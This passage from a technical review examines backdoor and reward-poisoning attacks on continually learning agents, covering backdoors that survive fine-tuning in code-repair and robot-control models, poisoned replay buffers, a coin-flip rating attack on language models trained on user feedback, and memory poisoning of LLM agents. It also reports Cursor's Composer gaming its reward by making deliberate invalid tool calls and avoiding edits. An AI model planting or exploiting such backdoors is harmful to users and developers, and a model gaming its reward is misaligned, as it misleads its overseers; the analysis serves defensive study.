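An attacker who can supply a part or a training partner doesn't have to break into the owner's server. That matters for a robot that works for years, since its owner will probably replace parts and add other machines.

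### When honest training continues

The robot corrects an ordinary poisoned preference by occasionally trying the other lift and seeing the result. This doesn't work for a backdoor if the sticker that triggers it never appears during later training, because the robot gets no evidence about what to do when it sees the sticker. Later training can still weaken the response by accident, because it changes weights the response depends on.

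Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that this erosion can be slow. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, 64,000 further training steps against normal opponents lowered the trigger's success rate by only 5 per cent. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), further training on two standard control problems, for 1 million steps in one and 5 million in the other, gradually weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. Varying the learning rate during this training weakened the backdoor even less and spoiled the agent's ordinary performance. In each case the victim kept practising the same task, which may have changed its weights less than a new task would.

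Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three language models that repair software and tracked it through a change in the kind of training. When a model read a certain comment, it issued a command to send stored credentials to the attacker. A developer unaware of the backdoor then trained the models, first on examples of successful repairs and then with reinforcement learning on repair tasks.

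| Model size (parameters) | Before the developer's training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning barely weakened what remained of the backdoor. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a change of one point is not meaningful. The developer made 3,000 updates in the first stage and took only 150 steps in the second, so the figures don't show that reinforcement learning removes less of a backdoor than the first stage's training does. The largest model solved 33.7 per cent of a set of benchmark problems before the attacker altered it and 6.7 per cent afterwards, a drop that anyone who knew the original score would have noticed.

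An attacker can design a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model so that ordinary training would interfere less with the backdoor. The trigger then worked in 74 per cent of trials after training on examples and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The attack places the backdoor in the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least. After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the trigger worked 79.8 per cent of the time on real robots, compared with 36.6 per cent for an earlier attack.

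### False memories in image classifiers

Research on continual learning has followed backdoors over longer sequences of tasks. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a network with elastic weight consolidation on five shuffled-digit tasks like those Kirkpatrick and colleagues used. The attacker did not alter the first task, but in every later task it added a small grey square to 1 per cent of the training images and labelled those images as 0.

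They then tested the network on the first task with the square on some of the test images. Accuracy was 98.0 per cent when no image had the square, 92.0 per cent when a tenth of them did, and 68.6 per cent when half did. The network had not forgotten the first task, since its accuracy without the square was as good as without an attack (97.8 per cent). It had learned to give a wrong answer when the square was present, which Umer and colleagues nevertheless describe as forcing it to forget the task. Their figures imply that the square caused a wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the images that had it, compared with about 15 per cent when the attacker poisoned only the last task.

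The trigger thus worked in a task that the attacker had not tampered with. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a sticker that the attacker introduces in building C and that misleads the robot when it returns to building A.

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, used a frame too faint for people to see as the trigger and tested it on five learning methods. Two of these use generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old images for the classifier to train on. When the frame was added to all the test images except the 0s, accuracy on the first task fell from 88 to 10 per cent for elastic weight consolidation and from 96 to 12 per cent for generative replay. Accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed.

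Generative replay should resist this attack because it keeps showing the network clean images from the first task. The attacker overcame this by adding the frame to images from the first task and mixing them into the data for later tasks. In both studies the attacker was still poisoning the last task, so neither shows how long a backdoor survives after the attacker stops.

### Backdoors that survive new tasks

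In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted backdoors in the first task of a sequence and measured how well they worked after each later one. Three older attacks weakened as the network learned new tasks. In one example, a trigger added to a picture of a dog made the network answer "cat", but the three attacks failed after the second, third and fourth tasks respectively.

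Guo and colleagues attributed the fading to changes in the weights, so they looked for parts of the network that changed little. After the first of five tasks, they used Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, to pick out 200 neurons important to that task. Over the next four tasks, the weights of these neurons moved by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. Their "latent" attack ties the trigger to the important neurons. The attacker controls the training of only one task, and all later training is clean.

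They tested the latent attack on six continual learning methods, two networks and three sets of images. The trigger worked in about 90 per cent of cases on average and never in fewer than 82 per cent. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks, the trigger's success rate averaged 93.4 per cent and was lowest, at 85 per cent, after the final task. An orange ball in front of the camera also worked as a trigger, in 82 and 86 per cent of cases for the two methods they tried.

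Guo and colleagues also report an average of 92 per cent for a "blind" attack, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor persists. The attack corrupts the training code the victim uses for every task, so it can renew the backdoor each time.

Even for the latent attack, ten tasks are few compared with an agent's long working life. In one set of tests, the trigger's success rate fell by up to 1.4 points per task. If it kept falling at that rate, it would drop 50 points after about 36 tasks. The latent attacker also controls all of one task's training, which gives it far more power than someone who can only falsify a delivery log.

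### Replay carries old poison forward

A replay buffer of clean images protected the other tasks in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments. If the buffer itself contains poisoned records, the agent trains on them along with the genuine ones. Uniform replay samples every record with equal probability, so it doesn't increase the poisoned records' share of the buffer, but the agent keeps training on them in tasks where the attacker is no longer present.

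How long this lasts depends on how the buffer discards old records. The SAC agent in Nolle and colleagues' parking experiment kept its last million steps and spent 500,000 steps on each task, so a false record from the middle of the first task would have stayed in its buffer until the middle of the third. Classifiers often use much smaller buffers that keep a random sample of everything seen so far, so an early record may never drop out. If an attacker poisons 1 per cent of the first of ten equally long tasks, a random sample of 2,000 records will contain two false ones, on average, at the end of the tenth.

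An attacker may not need false records at all. In *Amnesia* (2026), Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani attack the program that chooses which stored images a classifier practises on, and leave the images, labels and weights alone. They assume that the owner audits the replay, so the attacker must keep the number of replayed images fixed and the mix of classes close to normal. It looks for the mix that solves

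$$\max_{p}\; \sum_c u_c\, p_c \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Div}(p, p_0) \le \delta$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the replayed images, $p_0$ is the mix of classes in the buffer, and $u_c$ is a score for how much harm the attacker expects from replaying that class. In the experiments, the score was the network's recent average error on the class. The distance $\text{Div}$ is either the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

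The limit $\delta$ on total variation was 0.1, and the attacker chose 50 images at a time from a buffer of 500. With ten equally common classes, the 50 would normally include five images of each. The limit would allow the attacker to replace all five images of one class with five more of another, so the network would get no practice on the missing class.

The attack substantially lowered accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. These are percentages for plain experience replay and for ER-ACE, which was usually the most robust of the four methods tested:

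| Images and method | No attack | Kullback–Leibler limit | Total variation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain replay | 50.4 | 29.3 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ER-ACE | 65.2 | 34.2 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-100, plain replay | 35.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ER-ACE | 44.2 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain replay | 17.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ER-ACE | 23.5 | 13.1 | 10.5 |

It is less clear how the attack halved accuracy. For plain replay on CIFAR-10, Sharshar and colleagues report that 95 per cent of batches used no more than 5 per cent of the permitted departure from the normal mix of classes. Swapping one image in 50 for one of another class would use 20 per cent of the total variation limit. On these figures, most batches had practically the normal mix, so a shift between classes can hardly explain the loss of accuracy.

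The attacker also chooses which images to replay within each class, and the audit doesn't check that choice. Yet in a separate test with ER-ACE, favouring images with high errors without controlling the class mix as the attack does raised accuracy from 65.2 to 68.6 per cent. The result needs an independent check that separates the choice of classes from the choice of images.

### Replay buffers in reinforcement learning

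Sharshar and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Reinforcement learning with a replay buffer similarly uses a program to draw stored records for further training, so someone who controlled that program could keep the agent from practising an old skill. A lifelong agent's records have no class labels to audit, but its owner could check how often each task is replayed. That check would miss an attacker who replayed plenty of trips from building A but left out every trip in which the north lift arrived on time.

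Some agents use prioritised replay, which replays surprising records more often. A false reward is surprising until the agent learns to expect it, so prioritised replay might give a few false records more influence than uniform replay would. False records may also be harder to spot than mislabelled images, because a record that was accurate in building A can be wrong in building B.

SleeperNets can place false records in a replay buffer, but its experiments attacked only PPO agents, which don't keep one. They therefore didn't test the effect of a lasting buffer. If an agent keeps one, the owner has to clean both the buffer and the weights. Restoring old weights won't help for long if the agent trains on the same poisoned records again. Emptying the buffer leaves the backdoor in the weights and removes the agent's protection against forgetting.

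### Planting and triggering in one deployment

An attacker plants a backdoor in a single-task agent before release and uses it afterwards. If the agent alternates between training and use, the attacker can do both within one deployment. An attacker could plant a response to the sticker during the robot's first month in a building, wait while the owner evaluates the robot, and put up the sticker the following week. The evaluation would show only how the robot behaves without the sticker. Agents backdoored by the SleeperNets attack kept at least 96.5 per cent of their normal score when tested without the trigger.

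Using the trigger on an agent that is still learning can weaken the backdoor, because the agent then receives honest rewards for what it does. Suppose the robot keeps separate estimates for trips with the sticker in view, and the attack has left these at 1 for the south lift and 0 for the north. The true on-time rates are 60 and 80 per cent. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the south lift soon falls to about 0.6. The estimate for the north lift passes 0.6 after 14 trips in that lift with honest rewards, on average. If the robot explores by choosing a lift at random on 15 per cent of trips, it takes the north lift on 7.5 per cent of them and needs nearly 190 trips past the sticker to unlearn the response.

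A neural network might recover sooner, because what it learns about the lifts on other days could carry over to days with the sticker. An attacker could keep the agent from unlearning the backdoor by showing the trigger rarely or only while the weights are frozen. An owner who freezes the weights for safety also prevents this unlearning.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a backdoor survives a sequence of reinforcement learning tasks. Guo and colleagues' results with classifiers suggest that it could, especially if the agent protects its important weights. But the language-model agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiments lost most of an ordinary backdoor after one change of training. A lifelong agent also chooses where it goes, so its own policy partly determines whether it meets the trigger again and gets a chance to unlearn the response.

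## Deployed systems that keep training on their users

An attacker can plant a backdoor and use it within one deployment only if the system keeps training while people use it. Most language models are not trained this way. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) writes that companies usually train on fixed data sets or paid workers' labels and release a new model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two models that it retrains several times a day on its users' responses.

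### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain illustrates the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

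$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.

Cursor's model chooses partly at random, and training makes the choices that earned reward more likely and the others less likely. This method works only on choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can collect the data for the next update. That cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

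*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results are no worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

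Both models alternate between training and use, as Xu said lifelong agents do, and carry their weights from one version to the next. But they don't face a series of clearly separate tasks. The work changes as users bring new projects, and many projects are in progress at once. Cursor published these accounts before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product became Grok Build on 30 November, and its new owner may train it differently.

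### A model that games its reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer earned a better reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

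This is reward hacking rather than poisoning, because the users in these cases responded honestly but the rule that turned their responses into rewards had a gap. In a poisoning attack, the rule may be sound, but somebody feeds it false responses. Reward hacking can also happen without users. Cursor reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, also found ways to game its reward on synthetic tasks, where automatic tests supplied the reward.

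Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with reward hacking in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done. An attacker who praises bad work removes this protection, which depends on users being honest, at least for kinds of work where few other people give feedback.

### How far the practice extends

Other companies also train on live feedback. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that replaced its reward model (a network trained to predict how good a recommendation is) with rewards taken directly from users' behaviour. In live tests, the direct rewards raised watch time by 0.610 per cent, compared with 0.537 per cent for the reward model. The report says that real feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking. Real feedback also gives users, including dishonest ones, more direct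 influence over training.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains the language model through a reward model rather than directly on user feedback. The reward model predicts how likely a user is to give a reply a "Love" reaction, and over ten past updates its predictions correlated closely with the real rate ($r = 0.95$). The paper recommends combining the reward model with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

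RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to build a loop like Cursor's for code completion, so other companies can use the method without having to invent it themselves. *Position* (2026) argues that more designers should adopt it, because an imperfect agent that still receives rewards after its release has a lifelong learning problem, and ignoring those rewards sacrifices performance indefinitely.

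Deployed systems that keep training are less common than the research literature might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Companies that use reinforcement learning in production usually confine it to one part of a larger system. In its advertising auctions, for example, Meta uses it to tune the settings of an existing bidding program and deploys only the tuned program. An attacker who poisoned that learner could change only those settings.

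### Ratings that change a model for everyone

In a system like Composer, the model writes the responses it is trained on, and users only react to them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple way for a user to get false answers into the training data anyway. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true answer on heads and a false one on tails, then gives the false answers a thumbs up and the true ones a thumbs down. After the next round of training, the model may give the false answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

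The coin flip makes the model give the false answer about half the time. The attacker needs the model to give that answer sometimes, so that there is something to reward, but not always, because the reward would then change little. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of trials when told to flip a coin, but Hillel and colleagues tested only this step on GPT-5. They did the training on two much smaller models, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters each.

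In the main experiments, Zephyr trained on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public data set. One set of false ratings favoured answers that treated an invented animal called a wag as real. Others favoured false financial news or code that skips a security check on web connections. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training.

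| False content | Choice between two answers | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent in the middle column, so some of these results show uncertainty rather than a firm false belief. The score for the invented animal reached 65 per cent only when the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip instruction, and was 51 per cent without it. The model rarely repeated the false facts in response to open questions, which are closer to what users ask. Even with 5,000 false ratings in a set of 10,000, it repeated them in only 16 per cent of its answers. The insecure code is more worrying, because the model used it in most open-ended solutions after 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that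 strengthening something a model can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

These results come from KTO, which trains on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Under DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect on the invented animal was 11 per cent in the forced choice and 5 per cent in open answers. This is much weaker than the effect under KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

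They also found that the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that ordinary ratings on other subjects don't counteract the false ones. In a live product, however, some honest users would ask about the same subject and reject the false answer. The experiment didn't include such corrections, and it covered one round of training rather than a continuing cycle.

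*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier attack by Rando and Tramèr that used poisoned human ratings to corrupt the reward model itself, but notes that the amount of poisoned data it needed may be impractical.

### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a deployed system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Ingram (2016) reported Microsoft's statement that Tay was a machine learning project and that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". But Microsoft never fully explained how Tay learned. Fortune (2016) reported only that Microsoft had built it from public data and material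 written by staff, including comedians. Many people believed that users could make Tay repeat a phrase and then add it to its vocabulary, but Microsoft's apology didn't explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld. Tay is a weak precedent for poisoning a reinforcement learning agent because there is no public evidence that it learned from rewards.

### Agents that store their experience

Many language-model agents learn after release without any change to their weights. They save records of past tasks and look them up in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on such agents, describes the process in two steps. Before task $t$, the agent retrieves whatever in its memory seems relevant to the request $x_t$, and after the task it updates the memory with a record $\tau_t$ of what happened:

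$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after task $t$, $c_t$ is the retrieved material, and $\rho$ and $U$ are the agent's methods of retrieving and saving. The attacker alters what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, only during one task. If the agent saves the false text, it can retrieve that text in any later task.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how well attacks of this kind work on different agents. They identified four routes by which material enters an agent's memory and built a benchmark covering six classes of attack. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input did not cover attacks on its memory. Designing an agent to learn more from each task may therefore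 also make it easier to poison.

The attack may still be harder to carry out than the basic scheme suggests. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that many earlier attacks assumed direct access to the memory or the user's account. Another earlier attack, Zombie Agents, worked through web pages but needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, and removing duplicates from memory would prevent this.

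Rewards influence what some of these agents keep or reuse. *EvolvAttack* (2026) compares three designs. The first retrieves the most recent records, the second retrieves those most similar to the current request, and the third gives extra weight to records with high rewards. If an agent of the third kind multiplies similarity by reward, a false record with a similarity of 0.7 and a reward of 1 scores 0.70 and beats a genuine record with a similarity of 0.9 and a reward of 0.6, which scores 0.54. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such systems favour records of completed tasks even if the agent completed them unsafely. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests whether an agent's memory drifts towards risky shortcuts over three rounds when a simulated user praises the shortcuts and criticises safe responses that cost more.

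The attack in *OEP* (2026) gives an agent experiences that are correct in one task but misleading in others. For example, a delivery robot that had worked only in buildings with slow north lifts could accurately record that north lifts are slow, and then avoid a fast one in another building. Checking each record against the task it came from wouldn't reveal the problem.

Some agents turn their records into reusable instructions, called skills. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who only sends requests to such an agent. A trusted program summarises the resulting records into a skill, which can contain a backdoor. Deleting the records would leave the skill in place.

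### An attacker among a million users

Published facts about Cursor allow a rough estimate of how much of the data in a training loop like Tab's an attacker could supply. A German trade article, *Cursor Composer 1.5*, put Cursor's users at over a million in February 2026, so an attacker running 100 accounts of average activity would make up about 0.01 per cent of the total. The attacker's share of the training data could be larger, because Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on data from users who turn on Privacy Mode. If nine users in ten turned it on, the attacker's share would rise to about 0.1 per cent.

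Either share is tiny, but an attacker doesn't need to influence everything the model does. Suppose honest users see a particular insecure suggestion 1,000 times a day and accept it 5 per cent of the time. With Jain's example rewards, those responses add up to −200. Each false acceptance adds 0.75, so 267 of them, fewer than one in a million of Tab's daily requests, would make the total positive, and the model would learn to show the suggestion more. A real attack would be harder. The attacker would first have to write code that prompted the suggestion, and honest rejections of similar suggestions would also make the model less likely to show it, because the network uses the same weights for all of them.

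An attacker could also suppress a good suggestion. If honest users accept it 40 per cent of the time, their 1,000 responses add up to 150, and just over 600 false rejections would outweigh them. This takes more responses than promoting the bad suggestion, but the damage could last longer. Once the attacker stops, users who see a bad suggestion correct the model by rejecting it, but they can't accept a good suggestion that the model no longer shows them. The model would recover only when it showed the good suggestion at random.

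At the speeds Cursor reported, false responses could affect a released version of Tab within about two hours and of Composer within about five. The attacker could test whether the attack had worked and adjust it several times a day. The company could correct a mistake just as quickly if it noticed one.

Cursor would be less likely to notice a narrow attack than a broad one. Before release, it tests for a general loss of ability, and Hillel and colleagues' attacks caused almost none. When they inserted false ratings directly into the training data, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Cursor's monitoring caught Composer's excessive questions because they affected its behaviour across the whole product, but a bias towards one insecure line of code might not show up in any overall figure. Neither of Cursor's accounts describes a filter for dishonest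 feedback, though a company might reasonably keep one secret. Training on large batches gives some protection because a handful of false responses would have little effect.

That protection could weaken if Cursor adapts Composer to particular organisations or types of work, a plan that Jackson and colleagues mention. In a company with 200 programmers, one dishonest employee would be 0.5 per cent of the users, 50 times the share of the attacker with 100 accounts among a million.

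There appears to be no documented case of an outsider poisoning a reinforcement learning loop of this kind in a real product. Cursor's accounts mention only reward hacking, and Hillel and colleagues used simulated ratings. But the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a successful narrow attack would look to the company like a change in some users' preferences.

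## Telling an attack from a real change of task

A lifelong agent can't easily tell falsified rewards from a change of task, just as a company that trains its model on users' responses can't easily tell a false response from a new preference. Suppose an action that used to bring high rewards starts to bring low ones. The agent should disregard the new rewards if somebody has falsified them, but adapt to them if the task has changed. Most defences against poisoning make a learner less responsive to surprising rewards, which a lifelong agent needs in order to discover that it has a new task.

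### Two explanations for one record

In the earlier bandit, arm A has paid 0.6 on average and arm B 0.5. Suppose each reward is either 1 or 0, and A's recorded average now falls to 0.4 while B's stays the same. The task may have changed so that A really does pay 0.4, or A may still pay 0.6 while an attacker changes a random third of its 1s to 0s. The agent receives the same pattern of rewards in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both.

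Suppose that over the next $N$ steps it takes A $n$ times on average. If the task has changed, each choice of A loses 0.1, for a total of $0.1n$. If the rewards are false, each choice of B loses 0.1, for a total of $0.1(N-n)$. The two losses add up to

$$0.1\,n + 0.1\,(N-n) = 0.1\,N$$

so the larger of them is at least $0.05N$. Over 10,000 steps, every possible algorithm loses at least 500 units of reward in one of the two cases. Exploration doesn't help, because each new trial of A produces the same ambiguous evidence. An agent that chooses between the arms by flipping a coin loses exactly $0.05N$ either way, and no algorithm can guarantee less.

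The example applies when an attacker falsifies records. If the attacker alters the environment instead, as in Xu's experiments, A really is the worse arm temporarily, and the agent is right to switch.

### Information that breaks the tie

To do better than the coin flip, the agent needs information from outside the record, such as a limit on how many records the attacker can falsify. The attacker has to falsify one in five trials of A, on average, to make A appear to average 0.4 instead of 0.6. If the agent knows that the attacker can falsify at most 20 records, it can keep taking A for about 100 more trials. By then an attacker would have reached the limit, and new rewards from A would average 0.6 again. If they still average 0.4, the change is real, and the agent has lost 10 units of reward by continuing to take A.

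The agent could instead switch to B and keep trying A on 5 per cent of steps. If the change were real, it would then lose only 5 units in a task of 1,000 steps. But a forger with the same budget could keep the attack going for about 2,000 steps, and the agent would lose 190 units, so this strategy is better only if attacks are rare.

An attacker with a limited budget can achieve more in some tasks than in others, depending on how the task is structured. In the tasks that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues class as intrinsically robust, an attacker with a small budget can't force the agent to adopt the target policy. They also extend their test to sets of similar policies, because an attacker who can't impose its exact target may settle for a policy close to it.

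Verifying rewards is a more powerful way to detect an attack. Suppose A and B are lifts, and the delivery robot's owner can ask recipients whether a parcel really came late. An attacker has falsified the log, so that a third of the deliveries it marks as late by lift A were on time. If the owner checks 12 of the deliveries marked late, chosen at random, the chance of missing the forgery is less than 1 per cent. This works only if the attacker doesn't know which deliveries the owner will check and can't falsify the check. It wouldn't detect an attacker who waxed the floor to slow the robot, because those parcels really would be late.

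A known task schedule also helps. If the owner announces each move to a new building, the robot can treat any sudden change between moves as suspect. An attacker could respond by falsifying rewards just after a move, when a sudden change would not look suspicious.

The agent may also know which changes are plausible. If real changes like this one are nine times as common as forgeries, an agent that always follows an apparent change loses 0.01 per step on average instead of 0.05. Adversarial training can give an agent this knowledge, as it did for the in-context learners, but some cases need no training. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that if a reward lies outside the range the task could produce, the learner can clip it to that range. An attacker who knows which changes the agent finds plausible would choose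 a forgery that resembles an ordinary change.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use knowledge of the attacker's habits. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that gives the target policy a lead of $\epsilon$ over every other policy. If the leading policy is ahead by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker can't be responsible, because it would have stopped sooner. If the lead over some alternative is exactly $\epsilon$, the attacker may have pushed that alternative down. The defence works out the set $\mathcal{R}$ of true reward functions that could lie behind the poisoned one, and picks the policy with the best worst case:

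$$\max_\pi \; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \rho^\pi(R)$$

where $\rho^\pi(R)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$.

Applied to a bandit, this leads back to the coin flip. Suppose the record shows A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The smallest attack that produces this record lowers A and raises B by the same amount, so the true averages are $0.5+\alpha$ and $0.6-\alpha$ for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. An agent that takes A with probability $p$ earns

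$$p\,(0.5+\alpha) + (1-p)(0.6-\alpha) = 0.6 - 0.1\,p + \alpha\,(2p-1)$$

per step. If $p$ is below a half, a large $\alpha$ makes this as bad as one likes. At exactly a half, the agent earns 0.55 whatever $\alpha$ is, and a higher $p$ only lowers the guarantee.

The defence can do more in tasks with several states. In a chain of four states, the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the best possible policy 0.34. (Banihashem and colleagues' caption attaches −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but their theorem and the rest of the caption make sense only if it is the score under the true rewards.) However, the method doesn't account for real changes of task, so an agent that used it after one would hedge against an attacker who wasn't there. An attacker could also defeat the inference by giving the target policy a larger lead than the agent expects, though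 this would require somewhat larger changes to the rewards.

### Guarantees against corruption

Corruption-robust algorithms rely on the budget argument, but the learner doesn't need to know the budget. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee of this kind for tasks with many states. An adversary may replace both the rewards and the transitions in $C$ episodes, and the learner knows neither $C$ nor which episodes are corrupted. The adversary may put all the corruption at the start, which permanently damages standard algorithms because they rely on those episodes for exploration. The paper's algorithm runs several learners in parallel. Some find good actions quickly but are easy to mislead, and others tolerate more corruption and correct the quick ones.

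Wei and colleagues give each of their parallel learners a different guess about the total corruption. A learner with a high guess is safer but explores more than necessary when there is little corruption. The algorithm keeps comparing the learners' results to find a guess that fits.

Over $T$ episodes, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the task, the guarantees for finite environments have improved as follows:

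| Source | Regret at most of order | With $T$ = 10,000 and $C$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (2019) | $(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 7,600 |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) | $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 2,600 |
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 150 |

Regret for these algorithms is measured in true rewards. The last guarantee means that the learner loses about one unit of reward for each unit of corruption, on top of what it would lose by exploring anyway. No algorithm can improve on that in general. In linear decision processes, where the learner works with features instead of a table, the only algorithm with the same guarantee is too slow to be practical. The efficient version has a regret bound of $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$, about 714 in the same example.

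This is consistent with Jun and colleagues' attack on bandits, whose total changes grow only with the logarithm of $T$, because the two papers count corruption differently. Jun's attacker sees which arm the learner has chosen and changes the reward only if it isn't the arm the attacker wants. Wei's adversary must commit to a change before the learner chooses, and that change counts in full even if the learner then does something else. To imitate Jun's attack on the delivery robot under Wei's rules, the adversary would have to lower the north lift's average by 0.3 on every trip. Over 100,000 trips, that makes $C$ 30,000, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Someone who edits a log after the robot's trip can see the robot's choice first, as Jun's attacker does, so the owner can't take $C$ to be the number of records that this person falsifies.

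### Guarantees for a changing world

Algorithms for changing environments start from the opposite assumption, that a lasting change in rewards is real. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure "dynamic regret", which compares the learner with the best policy for each round instead of the best single policy overall. If the environment has $L$ constant periods and its changes add up to $V$, their algorithm, MASTER, has a dynamic regret of order

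$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\}$$

without knowing $L$ or $V$. No algorithm can improve on these rates, even if it does know them.

MASTER runs an ordinary learner that makes an optimistic forecast of its reward. In a stable environment, the learner's average reward over $t$ rounds should fall short of the forecast by no more than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. A larger shortfall shows that something has changed, so MASTER starts again. Short runs can detect large changes quickly, but small changes take longer to detect because the margin is about 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. MASTER therefore schedules copies of the learner with many different durations.

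The two kinds of guarantee suit opposite situations. Lykouris and colleagues point out that one corrupted episode amounts to two changes of environment, one into the false world and one back. A single lasting change, on the other hand, counts as corruption in every episode that follows it. For 10,000 episodes:

| What happens | Corruption bound, $\sqrt{T}+C$ | Change bound, $\sqrt{LT}$ |
|---|---|---|
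| 50 isolated false episodes | 150 | about 1,000 |
| One lasting change halfway through | 5,100 | about 140 |

The small figure in the last cell is misleading if the lasting change is forged. MASTER treats the false rewards as the current state of the world, so it scores well by its own measure when it follows them. In the two-armed example, it would lose about 500 units of true reward over the second half. Choosing one of these guarantees means deciding in advance whether to treat a lasting change as real.

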